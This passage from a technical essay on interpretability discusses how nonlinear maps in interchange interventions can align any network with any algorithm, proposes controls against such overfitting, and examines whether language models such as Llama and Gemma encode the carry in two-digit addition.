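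These shifts did not depend on $c$ being meaningful. With enough layers, we could send the four states to any four places, and so isolate any other way of dividing them into two pairs. A flexible map can rearrange the states of a larger network just as freely, even though there are many more of them.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves the same task. There are invertible maps, one for each layer, with which every swap produces exactly the output that the algorithm predicts. The copied values must come from real runs of the network, as they do in ordinary interchange interventions.

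| Assumption | In plain words | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the inputs one by one | Text and digital images, but not arbitrary real numbers |
| No collisions | Different inputs never give the same hidden state at any layer | Almost surely in transformers with random weights, if precision is unlimited |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible answer, without a tie | Usually, though a few tokens may be unreachable in models with large vocabularies |
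| Enough room | Each variable can have its own coordinate, in the order the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in every layer | Most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | We can test this |

The addition problems from earlier illustrate the main idea of the proof. The base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the causal model predicts 32 when we swap in the source's carry. We first choose a map that gives every hidden state a different value in every coordinate. This is possible because there are countably many states and uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself, so we can work out any variable from any coordinate.

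We now copy the carry's coordinate from the source. That coordinate identifies the input as 30 + 47, while the others still identify it as 17 + 25. No ordinary run produces this contradictory combination, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns for it. The causal model predicts 32, so we choose a state that makes the network output 32. Infinitely many states do, because small changes to a hidden state don't alter a clear answer, and we can always find one we haven't already used.

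If another algorithm had predicted 52, we would have chosen a state that produces 52. The map is a lookup table of answers for every possible swap, and the network only has to output them. Penalising unnatural states wouldn't prevent this, because the chosen state can be as close as we like to the state the network produces for 11 + 21.

The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve the information that later variables depend on. It requires the network to answer correctly only on runs without a swap, because the map can't change those answers. IIA usually counts only runs with a swap, so a map can score perfectly even on a network that fails the task.

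A rotation doesn't let us choose a convenient output for each swap separately, because it applies the same rule to every combination of coordinates.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. The map in the proof can jump abruptly between neighbouring states, which a reversible network can't do, and building it requires complete knowledge of the network and every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting".

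The theorem also doesn't cover new inputs. A lookup table for 1,000 swaps has no entry for the next one, so a map trained on limited data can score well on held-out swaps only if it has learned some regularity. We need experiments to tell whether that regularity is the network's own variable or a way for the map to do part of the task.

### Trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects, in which a three-layer network decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared three kinds of map: the original hidden units, a rotation, and a ten-layer RevNet. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

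With the rotation, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply at the third layer, as it had in the original study, but with the RevNet it was close to perfect at all three layers. The RevNet result is only weak evidence that the third layer encodes equality nonlinearly, because the most complex map also reached an IIA of over 0.80 at the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, where chance is 0.50. Sutter and colleagues also found that untrained networks were easier to match at later layers, which makes the high score at the third layer even less informative.

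Only one variable, the identity of the first object (the bottom row of the earlier table), stayed near 0.50 with all three maps. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist for it too, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. They ran 1.28 million inputs through the network, with ten random seeds, and no two inputs gave the same hidden state, which means the hidden states still contained the information.

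When they trained the RevNet on 1,000 swaps, its IIA on those same swaps was over 0.99, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, its training IIA never passed 0.55. They concluded that the map probably had too little capacity. The problem may also have been hard because the network had pushed inputs with the same answer so close together that the map had to magnify tiny differences to tell the objects apart. In the first layer, the closest states with different answers were about 40 times as far apart as the closest states with the same answer. By the third layer, this ratio was about 270.

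A chance-level result with a nonlinear map is therefore also inconclusive, because the variable may be absent or the map may be too small to capture it.

### Language models and new names

The second set of experiments used the task in which a language model has to name the person who receives something, such as Mary or John. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the first or second name in the opening is repeated later. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and swapped half of the mapped coordinates at the middle layer.

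Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The smaller trained models scored lower than their untrained versions, perhaps because training had confined their hidden states to fewer directions.

Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA in the largest model throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA tracked the model's accuracy most closely, and came near 100% only when training was complete.

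In these experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, the result changed:

| 410-million-parameter model | Nonlinear map, familiar names | Nonlinear map, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Perfect | No successful alignment |
| Trained | Perfect | Perfect |

The nonlinear map had apparently learned to handle particular names in the untrained model, whereas what it learned in the trained model carried over to names it had never seen. But the linear map also did reasonably well on new names in the trained model, so the nonlinear map's perfect score is only weak evidence for a nonlinear code.

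Nonlinear maps can also fail because of how they were trained. In one randomly initialised model, the map's loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly, so an experimenter who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a null result. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five copies of the largest model, they couldn't find a good map for one copy, even though it had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough.

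### Networks with a known algorithm

Random networks show that a map can succeed where there is nothing to find. A different experiment shows whether it can choose between two algorithms when we know which one the network uses. Sutter and colleagues set a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the second pair is equal and at least one of the other pairs is too. Two algorithms solve it:

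- The first checks whether pairs one and two are both equal, and whether pairs two and three are both equal. It answers "true" if either check succeeds.
- The second checks whether pair two is equal, and whether pair one or pair three is equal. It answers "true" if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's two checks in chosen coordinates of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second algorithm's checks. They did this by running swaps during training and adjusting the network until it responded as the algorithm predicted. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it:

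| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | First | About 1.00 | Nearly perfect |
| First algorithm | Second | About 0.75 | Nearly the same |
| Second algorithm | First | About 0.65 | Perfect |
| Second algorithm | Second | About 1.00 | Perfect |

Swapping through the linear map revealed the right algorithm both times, but swapping through the nonlinear map hardly distinguished the two algorithms. This is the clearest evidence in the paper against relying on a high nonlinear score. These networks do the task perfectly, so checking their competence would not have revealed the problem. The test swaps were new, so the problem wasn't simply memorisation of the training pairs.

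### The 2025 shared task

Nonlinear methods have also appeared in a public competition run by BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Entrants tried to improve on the results in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), entrants to one part had to submit an invertible map and its trained inverse, and the organisers scored these on a private test set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that one team entered this part, with two extensions of DAS.

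The larger version adds an MLP followed by tanh, a function that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler version uses only tanh. On the questions about cities, these were the scores for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
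| DAS with MLP and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

Gains of 8 to 12 points are large for this benchmark. On the multiple-choice questions, where DAS already did well, the gains were at most 4 points. The simple version did about as well as the larger one almost everywhere, but it brought no improvement on the carry variable.

If the swap undoes the tanh exactly, the tanh version can't show that language models encode these attributes nonlinearly. Suppose the rotated base vector is (0.5, −1) and the rotated source vector is (2, 0.3). If we apply tanh to every coordinate, copy the first one from source to base, and undo the tanh, we get (2, −1), the same result as copying the first coordinate without tanh. The swap also remains linear with any other invertible function that acts on each coordinate separately, though the function can change how training goes.

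The larger version does mix coordinates, but Arad and colleagues write that the team applied the MLP only during training. If so, the swaps that produced the scores went through the rotation alone, and the gains came from training this rotation differently. The gains would then be evidence that ordinary DAS hadn't found the best rotation, not that the variables were encoded nonlinearly. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) don't list a paper by this team, so this account depends on the organisers' short description.

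The training is also suspect because Mueller and colleagues did not search thoroughly for the best settings for their original methods, and they expected that all the tasks had room for improvement. The tanh may have helped by preventing a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the search. Until someone compares all three methods with equally careful tuning, we can explain the results without assuming a nonlinear encoding.

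Arad and colleagues are cautious for a different reason. They cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem and ask for more controls to rule out the possibility that the map itself has learned the variable. The concern is warranted when a nonlinear map is active while the swaps are scored.

### Controls for a flexible map

Researchers faced a similar problem with powerful probes, and the same general remedy applies: measure what the method can achieve where it should find nothing. For a flat linear result, a reasonable protocol would be:

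1. Fix the site, the intervention size and the number of training pairs. Keep some of the content, such as names or pairs of digits, entirely out of training.
2. Train maps of increasing complexity, beginning with the original coordinates and a rotation, then RevNets with one, two, four and eight layers.
3. Train every map again on an untrained copy of the network, with the same data, number of steps and number of random seeds.
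4. Train every map again on the trained network, but with a false causal model that also solves the task.
5. For each map, subtract the higher of the two control scores from the score for the hypothesised causal model.

For a map $\phi$, the gain is then

$$\text{gain}(\phi) = \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{hypothesis}}(\phi) - \max\left\{\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{untrained}}(\phi),\ \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{false}}(\phi)\right\}$$

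If the tests have different floors, we should normalise the scores before comparing them. In the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to use the first algorithm, the linear map scored 1.00, but correcting for the false-model control alone reduces this to a gain of 0.25. The nonlinear map also scored close to 1.00, but its gain is close to zero.

A genuine nonlinear encoding should produce the opposite pattern. These made-up scores show what it might look like:

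| Map | Hypothesis | Untrained network | False causal model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RevNet, one layer | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| RevNet, four layers | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| RevNet, eight layers | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The eight-layer map has the highest IIA but provides almost no evidence. The one-layer map provides the best evidence because it does much better with the hypothesis than with either control. Since we would be choosing the best of several maps, we should confirm its gain over the controls on fresh pairs.

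A comparison with an untrained network isn't enough by itself, because training may give a network clean linear features that a flexible map can combine into a variable the network never computes. In a network trained on Othello, for example, a nonlinear map could probably swap the colour of a disc by combining whose disc it is with which colour is to move. The swap might easily work better than in an untrained network, which has neither feature in a clean form, even though the trained network has no need for colour.

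The false causal model has to be comparable to the original. For instance, the identity of the first object is a poor control for an equality variable, because it can take a huge number of values and equality can take only two. For a variable $V$ with the values +1 and −1, a closer control uses an unrelated feature $U$ of the input with the same two values. The false model computes $W = VU$ and later multiplies $W$ by $U$, which recovers $V$ because $U^2 = 1$. The false model therefore solves the task whenever the original does.

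The two models imply different results for swaps. Swapping $V$ gives the base the source's value, $V_s$. Swapping $W$ gives it $V_sU_sU_b$, which is the opposite of $V_s$ whenever $U$ differs between the two runs. If $U$ is balanced and independent of the rest of the input, the do-nothing floor for $W$ is 0.5. If a map does as well with $W$ as with $V$, it can compute such products itself, so its success with $V$ is not good evidence about the network.

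Sometimes $W$ is the better variable, as when $V$ is the colour of an Othello disc and $U$ is the colour to move. Several choices of $U$ are therefore worth testing with a rotation before trying a nonlinear map.

When the nonlinear map also fails, we need to know whether it could have succeeded. We can test this with a variable that linear swaps already transfer at the same site. We scramble the hidden vectors with a fixed RevNet with random weights, train the map on the scrambled vectors, and undo the scrambling before the network continues. The network itself is unchanged, but a rotation should no longer be able to isolate the variable. If swaps through the trained map transfer the variable, the map has enough capacity and training for a code about that complicated. Otherwise, its failure with the original variable is very weak evidence that the site doesn't encode that variable.

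### Whether to keep the maps linear

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The known-algorithm experiment is the best argument for this, since the researchers could identify the algorithm they had put there only with the linear map. The linear map's IIA also rose as the largest Pythia model improved on the naming task, whereas the eight-layer map's IIA was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues write that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't formalise the intuition. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may do some of the task.

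The argument against allowing only linear maps is that every variable that the network encodes nonlinearly will then look absent. For example, a rotation misses the onion codes found in small recurrent networks.

*solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring* also uses a nonlinear version of DAS, applied to BlueDot's puzzle network at the layer where a linear probe couldn't detect whether a text mentioned a country. The solvers isolated a single nonlinear coordinate, and copying it between runs flipped the network's answer. The nonlinear map is convincing here because another solver's edits confirmed the same feature using a different method.

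Some evidence for hidden nonlinear structure is much weaker. In the task with three pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also trained networks without forcing them to use either algorithm. During training, linear IIA for the first algorithm rose and then fell in the last two layers, while nonlinear IIA remained nearly perfect. They hypothesize that the network may have begun with a simple encoding and later made it nonlinear. But nonlinear maps often scored above 0.80 on random networks in this task too, so the consistently high nonlinear IIA doesn't show that the variable survived. A May 2026 paper that reports a nonlinear feature in the middle layers of language models needs the same random-network controls.

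Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is good reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise accepting a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. That seems right, but we can also choose one particular nonlinear shape in advance, instead of using a rotation or a large RevNet. *Roots for Verbs*, a talk at Heidelberg University, takes this approach to sentence structure. It replaces the usual exchange of coordinates with a partial move along a curve in hyperbolic space, which suits branching trees because the space expands rapidly away from any point.

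If a model encodes a variable as distance from a centre, we could learn a plane and a centre, then swap the distance while keeping the angle. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this takes roughly 12,000 trained parameters (two directions and a centre), far fewer than a full rotation. A map this small can memorise few answers, so it can fail if the model doesn't use this code. Success on new content where a linear swap of the same plane fails would be much stronger evidence of a nonlinear encoding than a perfect score from an eight-layer RevNet.

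## Applying the tests to the carry digit in addition

No single test identifies why swaps fail at every layer, but combining several results can rule out more causes than any one result can. The table lists what each cause predicts. A "late rise" in the size sweep means IIA, measured on pairs where the causal model predicts the source's answer, increases only when the swap covers nearly the whole vector. A dagger marks a result that also fits another row in the same column.

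| Cause of the flat result | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Size sweep | Joint linear swap | Nonlinear map at one site, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear encoding at one site | Low † | Large gain † | Late rise † | No gain † | Gain |
| Redundant linear copies | High † | No gain † | No rise † | Gain † | No gain † |
| Partial contributions from several layers | Partial † | No gain † | No rise † | Gain † | No gain † |
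| Wrong or absent variable | Any result † | Any result † | Late rise † | No gain † | No gain † |
| Failed search | High † | No gain † | Late rise † | No gain † | No gain † |
| Nonlinear copies at several sites | Low † | Large gain † | No rise † | No gain † | No gain † |

Even the one cell without a dagger has an exception. If the variable is wrong but the network encodes the information needed to compute it, as with disc colour in Othello, a nonlinear map may combine that information and beat its controls.

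In the bottom row, both usual explanations are true. A linear swap can't isolate the variable at any of the sites, and a nonlinear map at one site covers only that site. Only a joint swap across all the sites through nonlinear maps would work, and a method that flexible would need very strict controls.

An absent variable and a failed search can give identical results in all five columns. To tell them apart, we have to run the same search on a variable we know the site encodes.

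### The carry variable in MIB

The carry in two-digit addition is a real, unsettled case. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add by the school method, in which the units digits determine the carry added to the tens.

They ran DAS on the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. They used an intervention size of 16 and about 30,000 training examples. Discarding the problems that a model got wrong matters more for Gemma-2 2B, which got 65% of the additions right, than for Llama-3.1 8B, which got 96% right.

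These are the scores in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The masking method learns which of the original coordinates to swap, without rotating them. The tanh row comes from the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues describe.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Masking | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
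| DAS with tanh | No entry | 53 (65) |

Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma scores to be at chance and see "only faint signs of success" in Llama. They suspect that the difference comes from tokenization, since 17 is one token in Llama and two in Gemma. They suggest that the scores may be low because the carry variable is missing or is encoded nonlinearly, for example in an onion code.

The shared task didn't help decide between nonlinear encoding and distribution across layers. The tanh method matched DAS almost exactly, but its swaps may still be linear. Arad and colleagues list no carry score for the larger nonlinear method.

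### What a useless swap would score

To interpret 35% and 65%, we need to know how the pairs were built, but the paper describes this inconsistently. According to the main text, half of the pairs are random and the other half "do not change" the carry. But in its example of the second half, 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the carry changes from 1 to 0. The appendix confirms that the carry always flips in this half, as it does in another example, which pairs 27 + 64 = 91 with 21 + 60 = 81.

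A swap that does nothing therefore fails on every carry-flip pair. On random pairs, it succeeds whenever the two problems have the same carry, which happens about half the time. Its overall score is about 25%.

The carry-flip pairs have a more serious problem. If we remove the carry from 27 + 64, the causal model predicts 81, which is also the source's own answer. A swap that copies the source's entire answer would therefore pass without isolating the carry. For uniformly random digits, and if all the carry-flip pairs resemble the published examples, the expected scores are:

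| What the swap transfers | Carry-flip pairs | Random pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| Every digit of the answer except the last | 100% | 7% | 53% |
| The carry alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These floors are approximate. Copying the whole vector at the last layer of the final token should score about 50%, but the best whole-vector scores were 45% and 35%, so the actual pairs or the scoring must differ somewhat from what this calculation assumes.

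Llama's 65% is above all three floors, but it could still come from a swap that doesn't isolate the carry. For example, 100% on carry-flip pairs and 30% on random pairs would average 65%. Mueller and colleagues describe a pattern of this kind in the appendix. On carry-flip pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers, but on random pairs the result was "a total failure". They conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which changes with the carry in the carry-flip pairs.

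That explains Llama's score better than "faint signs of success" does, and it belongs in the "wrong or absent variable" row. It also explains how masking could beat DAS in Gemma without finding the carry. A mask can select more than 16 coordinates, so it may have copied more of the answer.

### Carries in written-out addition

Dalton studied carries in a different setting, where the fine-tuned and fully trained versions of Olmo-3 7B write out their working column by column before answering.

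Linear probes could decode some information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, they predicted the carry into a column with 71% and 74% accuracy in the two versions, averaged over layers, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, accuracy fell to 57% and 61%. Dalton fitted each probe to at most 192 problems, and each state has 4,096 coordinates, so the low accuracy could be due to too little data rather than the encoding. Dalton did not use nonlinear probes.

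Dalton ran the swaps with Boundless DAS at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, at two points in the working. For both versions, the best swap was at layer 7, just before the model works out the column that receives the carry. It succeeded on 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out pairs. In the fine-tuned version, it also disrupted other digits, leaving them all intact only 62.5% of the time.

These percentages are on a different scale from Llama's 65%, because a swap that does nothing scores 0 on Dalton's pairs. If we take doing nothing as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, Llama's 65% normalises to 0.53 and Dalton's 12.5% stays at 0.125. With the copy-everything floor, Llama's score falls to 0.30. The tasks also differ, because Llama answers immediately and Olmo-3 works through several steps.

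Dalton also copied whole layer-27 vectors at the eight tokens before the column calculation. This never produced the predicted answer, and a nonlinear code at those tokens can't explain the failure by itself. The tokens may have been the wrong ones, the swap may have come too late, or the model may also have stored the carry elsewhere.

The written working could also hold a copy of the carry. If the model has written that the tens column gives 12, it can read the carry from that text. Dalton tested this by blocking the model's attention to parts of its working in 51 problems. Blocking the sentence that applied a carry did not cause substantially more disruption than blocking a random sentence. Blocking the sentence before it as well made the fully trained version change the relevant digit significantly more often than blocking two random sentences did.

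We expect this pattern from redundant copies, although here the copies are in the text rather than in different layers. The evidence is confounded, because blocking both sentences also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

One sign of a partial effect came from 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, where copying the eight vectors at layer 27 raised the log-probability of the predicted digit, relative to the original digit, by 0.29 and 0.27 in the two versions. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the sample is small and the same swap failed on the controlled pairs.

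### How a model could add without a carry

Several accounts of how language models add differ from the school method and involve no carry. If one of them is correct, the failed swaps belong in the "wrong or absent variable" row.

According to *Close enough?* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that language models represent numbers on a helix and combine the helices for two numbers into one for their sum. This account of addition needs no carry, because the helix can be treated as a set of circles with different periods. On a circle with period 10, 17 is 0.7 of a turn from zero and 25 is 0.5 of a turn. Together they make 1.2 turns, which is the position of 2, so the answer ends in 2. On a circle with period 100, they make 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.42 of a turn. The two positions identify 42 without the model computing whether 7 + 5 exceeds 9.

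Changing the answer to 32 would require moving back a tenth of a turn on the larger circle. A swap from 30 + 47 can't do this, because it copies the position of 77. The result would be a number in the seventies or eighties that ends in 2. Such a swap changes the leading digits of the answer, which Mueller and colleagues suspect happened in Llama.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides evidence for this account in the same Llama-3.1 8B model. In the MLP at layer 18, 28 neurons form separate groups that each compute the sum for a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers could steer the answer by changing positions on these circles, but they had to multiply the radii by ten, so other features probably contribute too.

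Another account divides addition into parallel approximate and exact pathways. *Close enough?* describes Zhou and colleagues' version, in which MLP layers estimate the size of the answer and attention layers compute exact remainders. Lindsey and colleagues proposed a similar split for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, though Dalton considers their evidence suggestive rather than definitive. If one pathway estimates that 17 + 25 is about 40 and the other computes that the answer ends in 2, the model can output 42, the closest number to 40 that ends in 2. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the right answer.

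An experiment in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) fits this division. The researchers replaced the activity of neurons responsible for the units digit, using pairs of problems where the change should also have added a carry to the tens. The answer whose probability rose most had the new units digit but no carry, for example 572 instead of 582. Those neurons evidently don't pass on a carry, though another part of the model might compute one.

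A third account replaces the single algorithm with many small heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) attributes it to Nikankin and colleagues, who suggest that arithmetic emerges from collections of neurons. For example, one neuron might favour answers between 35 and 45, and another might favour answers ending in 2. If no neuron responds to the carry, the variable is absent and the "absent variable" row applies. If a few dozen neurons each respond to some combinations of units digits that produce a carry, the carry is partly present, so the "partial contributions" row applies and we would need a joint swap to move the carry.

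### A continuous carry and rotating digits

Two papers from 2026 appear to support the idea that language models represent a carry, or something close to it, in a more complicated form.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached. Partway through the answer, a linear probe on the last layer read the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2, with 96.8% accuracy.

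Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the next two columns to the right sum to 14 and 11, this quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the estimate is noisy, mistakes should be most common when the quantity is close to a whole number. The model's off-by-one errors clustered there, and a noise level of about 0.05 fitted them well.

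This is good evidence about the model's errors but weaker evidence for a separate carry variable. In the last layer, linear probes could also decode the digit the model was about to write and the last digit of the column's own sum, each with almost 99% accuracy. Subtracting the second digit from the first gives the carry in most cases, so the carry probe may have been computing that difference.

The steering experiment has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues moved states along the line from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" to the average for "digit 5, carry 2", and the model's output switched from 4 to 5. This direction changes the output digit as well as the carry, as the carry-flip pairs in MIB do.

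A linear swap would still work on a continuous carry if the carry had its own direction. The continuous carry is 1.2 for 17 + 25 and 0.7 for 30 + 47. Copying 0.7 into the first problem removes the carry, just as copying a 0 would. The swap fails only if the model also gets the last digit of the answer from the same quantity, because the last digit would then change from 2 to 7.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found what looks more like a nonlinear encoding. In Llama-3 8B, the directions that distinguish different sums of the units digits depend on the tens digits. When Yan edited the units digit of the answer, directions learned with one set of tens digits failed with others. A learned rotation made them work again, but random rotations didn't. The sum of the units digits also determines the carry, so a subspace that moves the carry correctly for one set of tens digits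 might fail for another.

However, the helix account predicts the same rotation. If the model represents the sum on a circle with period 100, adding 1 to the tens digits moves every sum forward by 10, which rotates the arrangement by 36 degrees. The directions would then depend on the tens digits even if the model did not represent the carry. Yan edited digits of the answer and did not try to change the carry alone, so this result fits the "wrong or absent variable" row at least as well as the "nonlinear encoding" row.

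### Evidence from swapping whole numbers

The strongest evidence about the carry in Llama comes from an experiment in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that had a different purpose. The experiment used DAS to swap one of the two numbers being added and leave the other alone. We can use such swaps to check whether the model has already stored a carry, regardless of the encoding.

Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 33 + 48. Both have a carry of 1. If we copy only the first number from the source, the model should now add 33 + 25 and answer 58, with no carry. But if it used a carry stored before the swap, it would answer 68. This would happen whether or not the swap also copied the source's carry, because both stored carries are 1.

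With random digits, an out-of-date carry would be wrong in 33% of swaps, so if the model relied on a stored carry, IIA for the number would be at most about 67%.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports IIA above 95% for both inputs in questions about weekdays, months and hours, measured at the last token just before the layer 18 MLP. It describes the same pattern for ordinary addition. The month questions are also evidence, because the model turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, which has a carry. Immediately after this MLP, IIA for the inputs drops sharply and IIA for the result reaches 100%.

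These scores suggest that the model isn't using a stored carry just before the MLP at layer 18, and that computation after that MLP doesn't depend on one. If a carry exists, it may be only inside the MLP, where a sweep of the residual stream would miss it whether its encoding is linear or nonlinear.

The carry might also be stored at another token and used later, but a result from Yan makes this unlikely. In Llama-3 8B, removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy on three-digit addition at 99.9% or more, so the last token no longer needed information from the others. Llama-3 8B is an earlier version of the model, and the two papers use different prompts, so the layer where this happens may not be exactly the same in both.

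The same scores make a failed search a less likely explanation for Llama, because DAS isolated the numbers and their sum in the same model with an intervention size of at most 16. The carry could still be harder to isolate.

This argument would be stronger with scores for addition alone, split by whether the carry should change. *Arithmetic in the Wild* was not testing for a carry and doesn't report that split in its main results. It also doesn't cover Gemma, where each digit is a separate token.

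### Small networks that do compute a carry

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined small models that were trained only on arithmetic and learned to carry. Swapping just the carry that decides a digit changed only that digit, and control swaps that kept the carry the same left the digit unchanged. The carry reached the answer by several routes, and no single component was necessary. This is an example of the "redundant linear copies" row in a network where the variable is known to exist.

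*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stores the incoming carry at each space, and its representations of the carry values form a ring. If the ring lies in a plane, a two-dimensional linear swap could change the carry, as with the circles for weekdays. The paper argues that large pretrained models may lack such a code because nothing in their training data forced them to carry systematically.

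*PLOT* (2026) matched three known carry variables to parts of a recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers. Its best method reached an average IIA of 0.936, so a carry is not inherently hard to locate with swaps.

How a model tokenizes numbers may affect how it learns to add them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether representations based on circles emerge. Gemma may therefore add differently from Llama, and the low carry scores in the two models may have different causes.

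### The missing tests and the next experiment

Most of the tests in the opening table have not been run on the carry in the two studies that tried to swap it:

| Test | Llama and Gemma in MIB | Olmo-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | Somewhat above the baseline |
| Nonlinear probe | None | None |
| Size sweep | 16 dimensions and the whole vector | About half of the dimensions, and whole vectors at up to eight tokens |
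| Joint swap | None | Up to eight neighbouring tokens at one layer |
| Nonlinear map, after controls | None | None |

It would be better to leave training a nonlinear map for the carry until later, even though it is the obvious way to follow up the suggestion of a nonlinear code. A flexible map could memorise which pairs of units digits produce a carry, and it would score well on the present pairs in MIB by copying the answer.

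It would be more informative to repeat the number swap with pairs chosen to expose a stored carry. In every pair, the base and the source would have the same carry, but the base with its new first number would have the opposite one, as in the example with 17 + 25 and 33 + 48. The experimenter would swap the first number at each layer and sort the answers:

| Answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
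| 58 | The model calculates the sum after the swap and uses no stored carry |
| 68 | The model uses a carry that it stored before the swap |
| 42 | The swap did not transfer the number |
| 81 | The swap transferred the source's whole answer |

This test needs only linear swaps of a number, which already work in Llama, but it could detect a stored carry in any encoding and at any number of sites. The small addition transformers would be a good positive control, because swaps made after those models have computed the carry should produce answers with the old carry. In Gemma, the experimenter could swap the units digit alone, because it has its own token.

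If answers like 68 are common at some layers, the carry exists there, and the remaining tests are worth running. The experimenter should then replace the carry-flip pairs in MIB with pairs like 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, where an intervention with no effect gives 42, copying the answer gives 77, copying only its tens digit gives 72, and changing the carry gives 32. Next, the experimenter would run a size sweep and a joint swap on those pairs, then train a nonlinear map with some digit pairs held out and test it on the held-out pairs.

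If answers like 58 dominate at every layer where the number can be swapped, the residual stream at those layers would contain no carry for a nonlinear map to extract. The experimenter should instead look inside the MLP that produces the sum, for example by swapping groups of its neurons and checking whether the answer changes by exactly 10.
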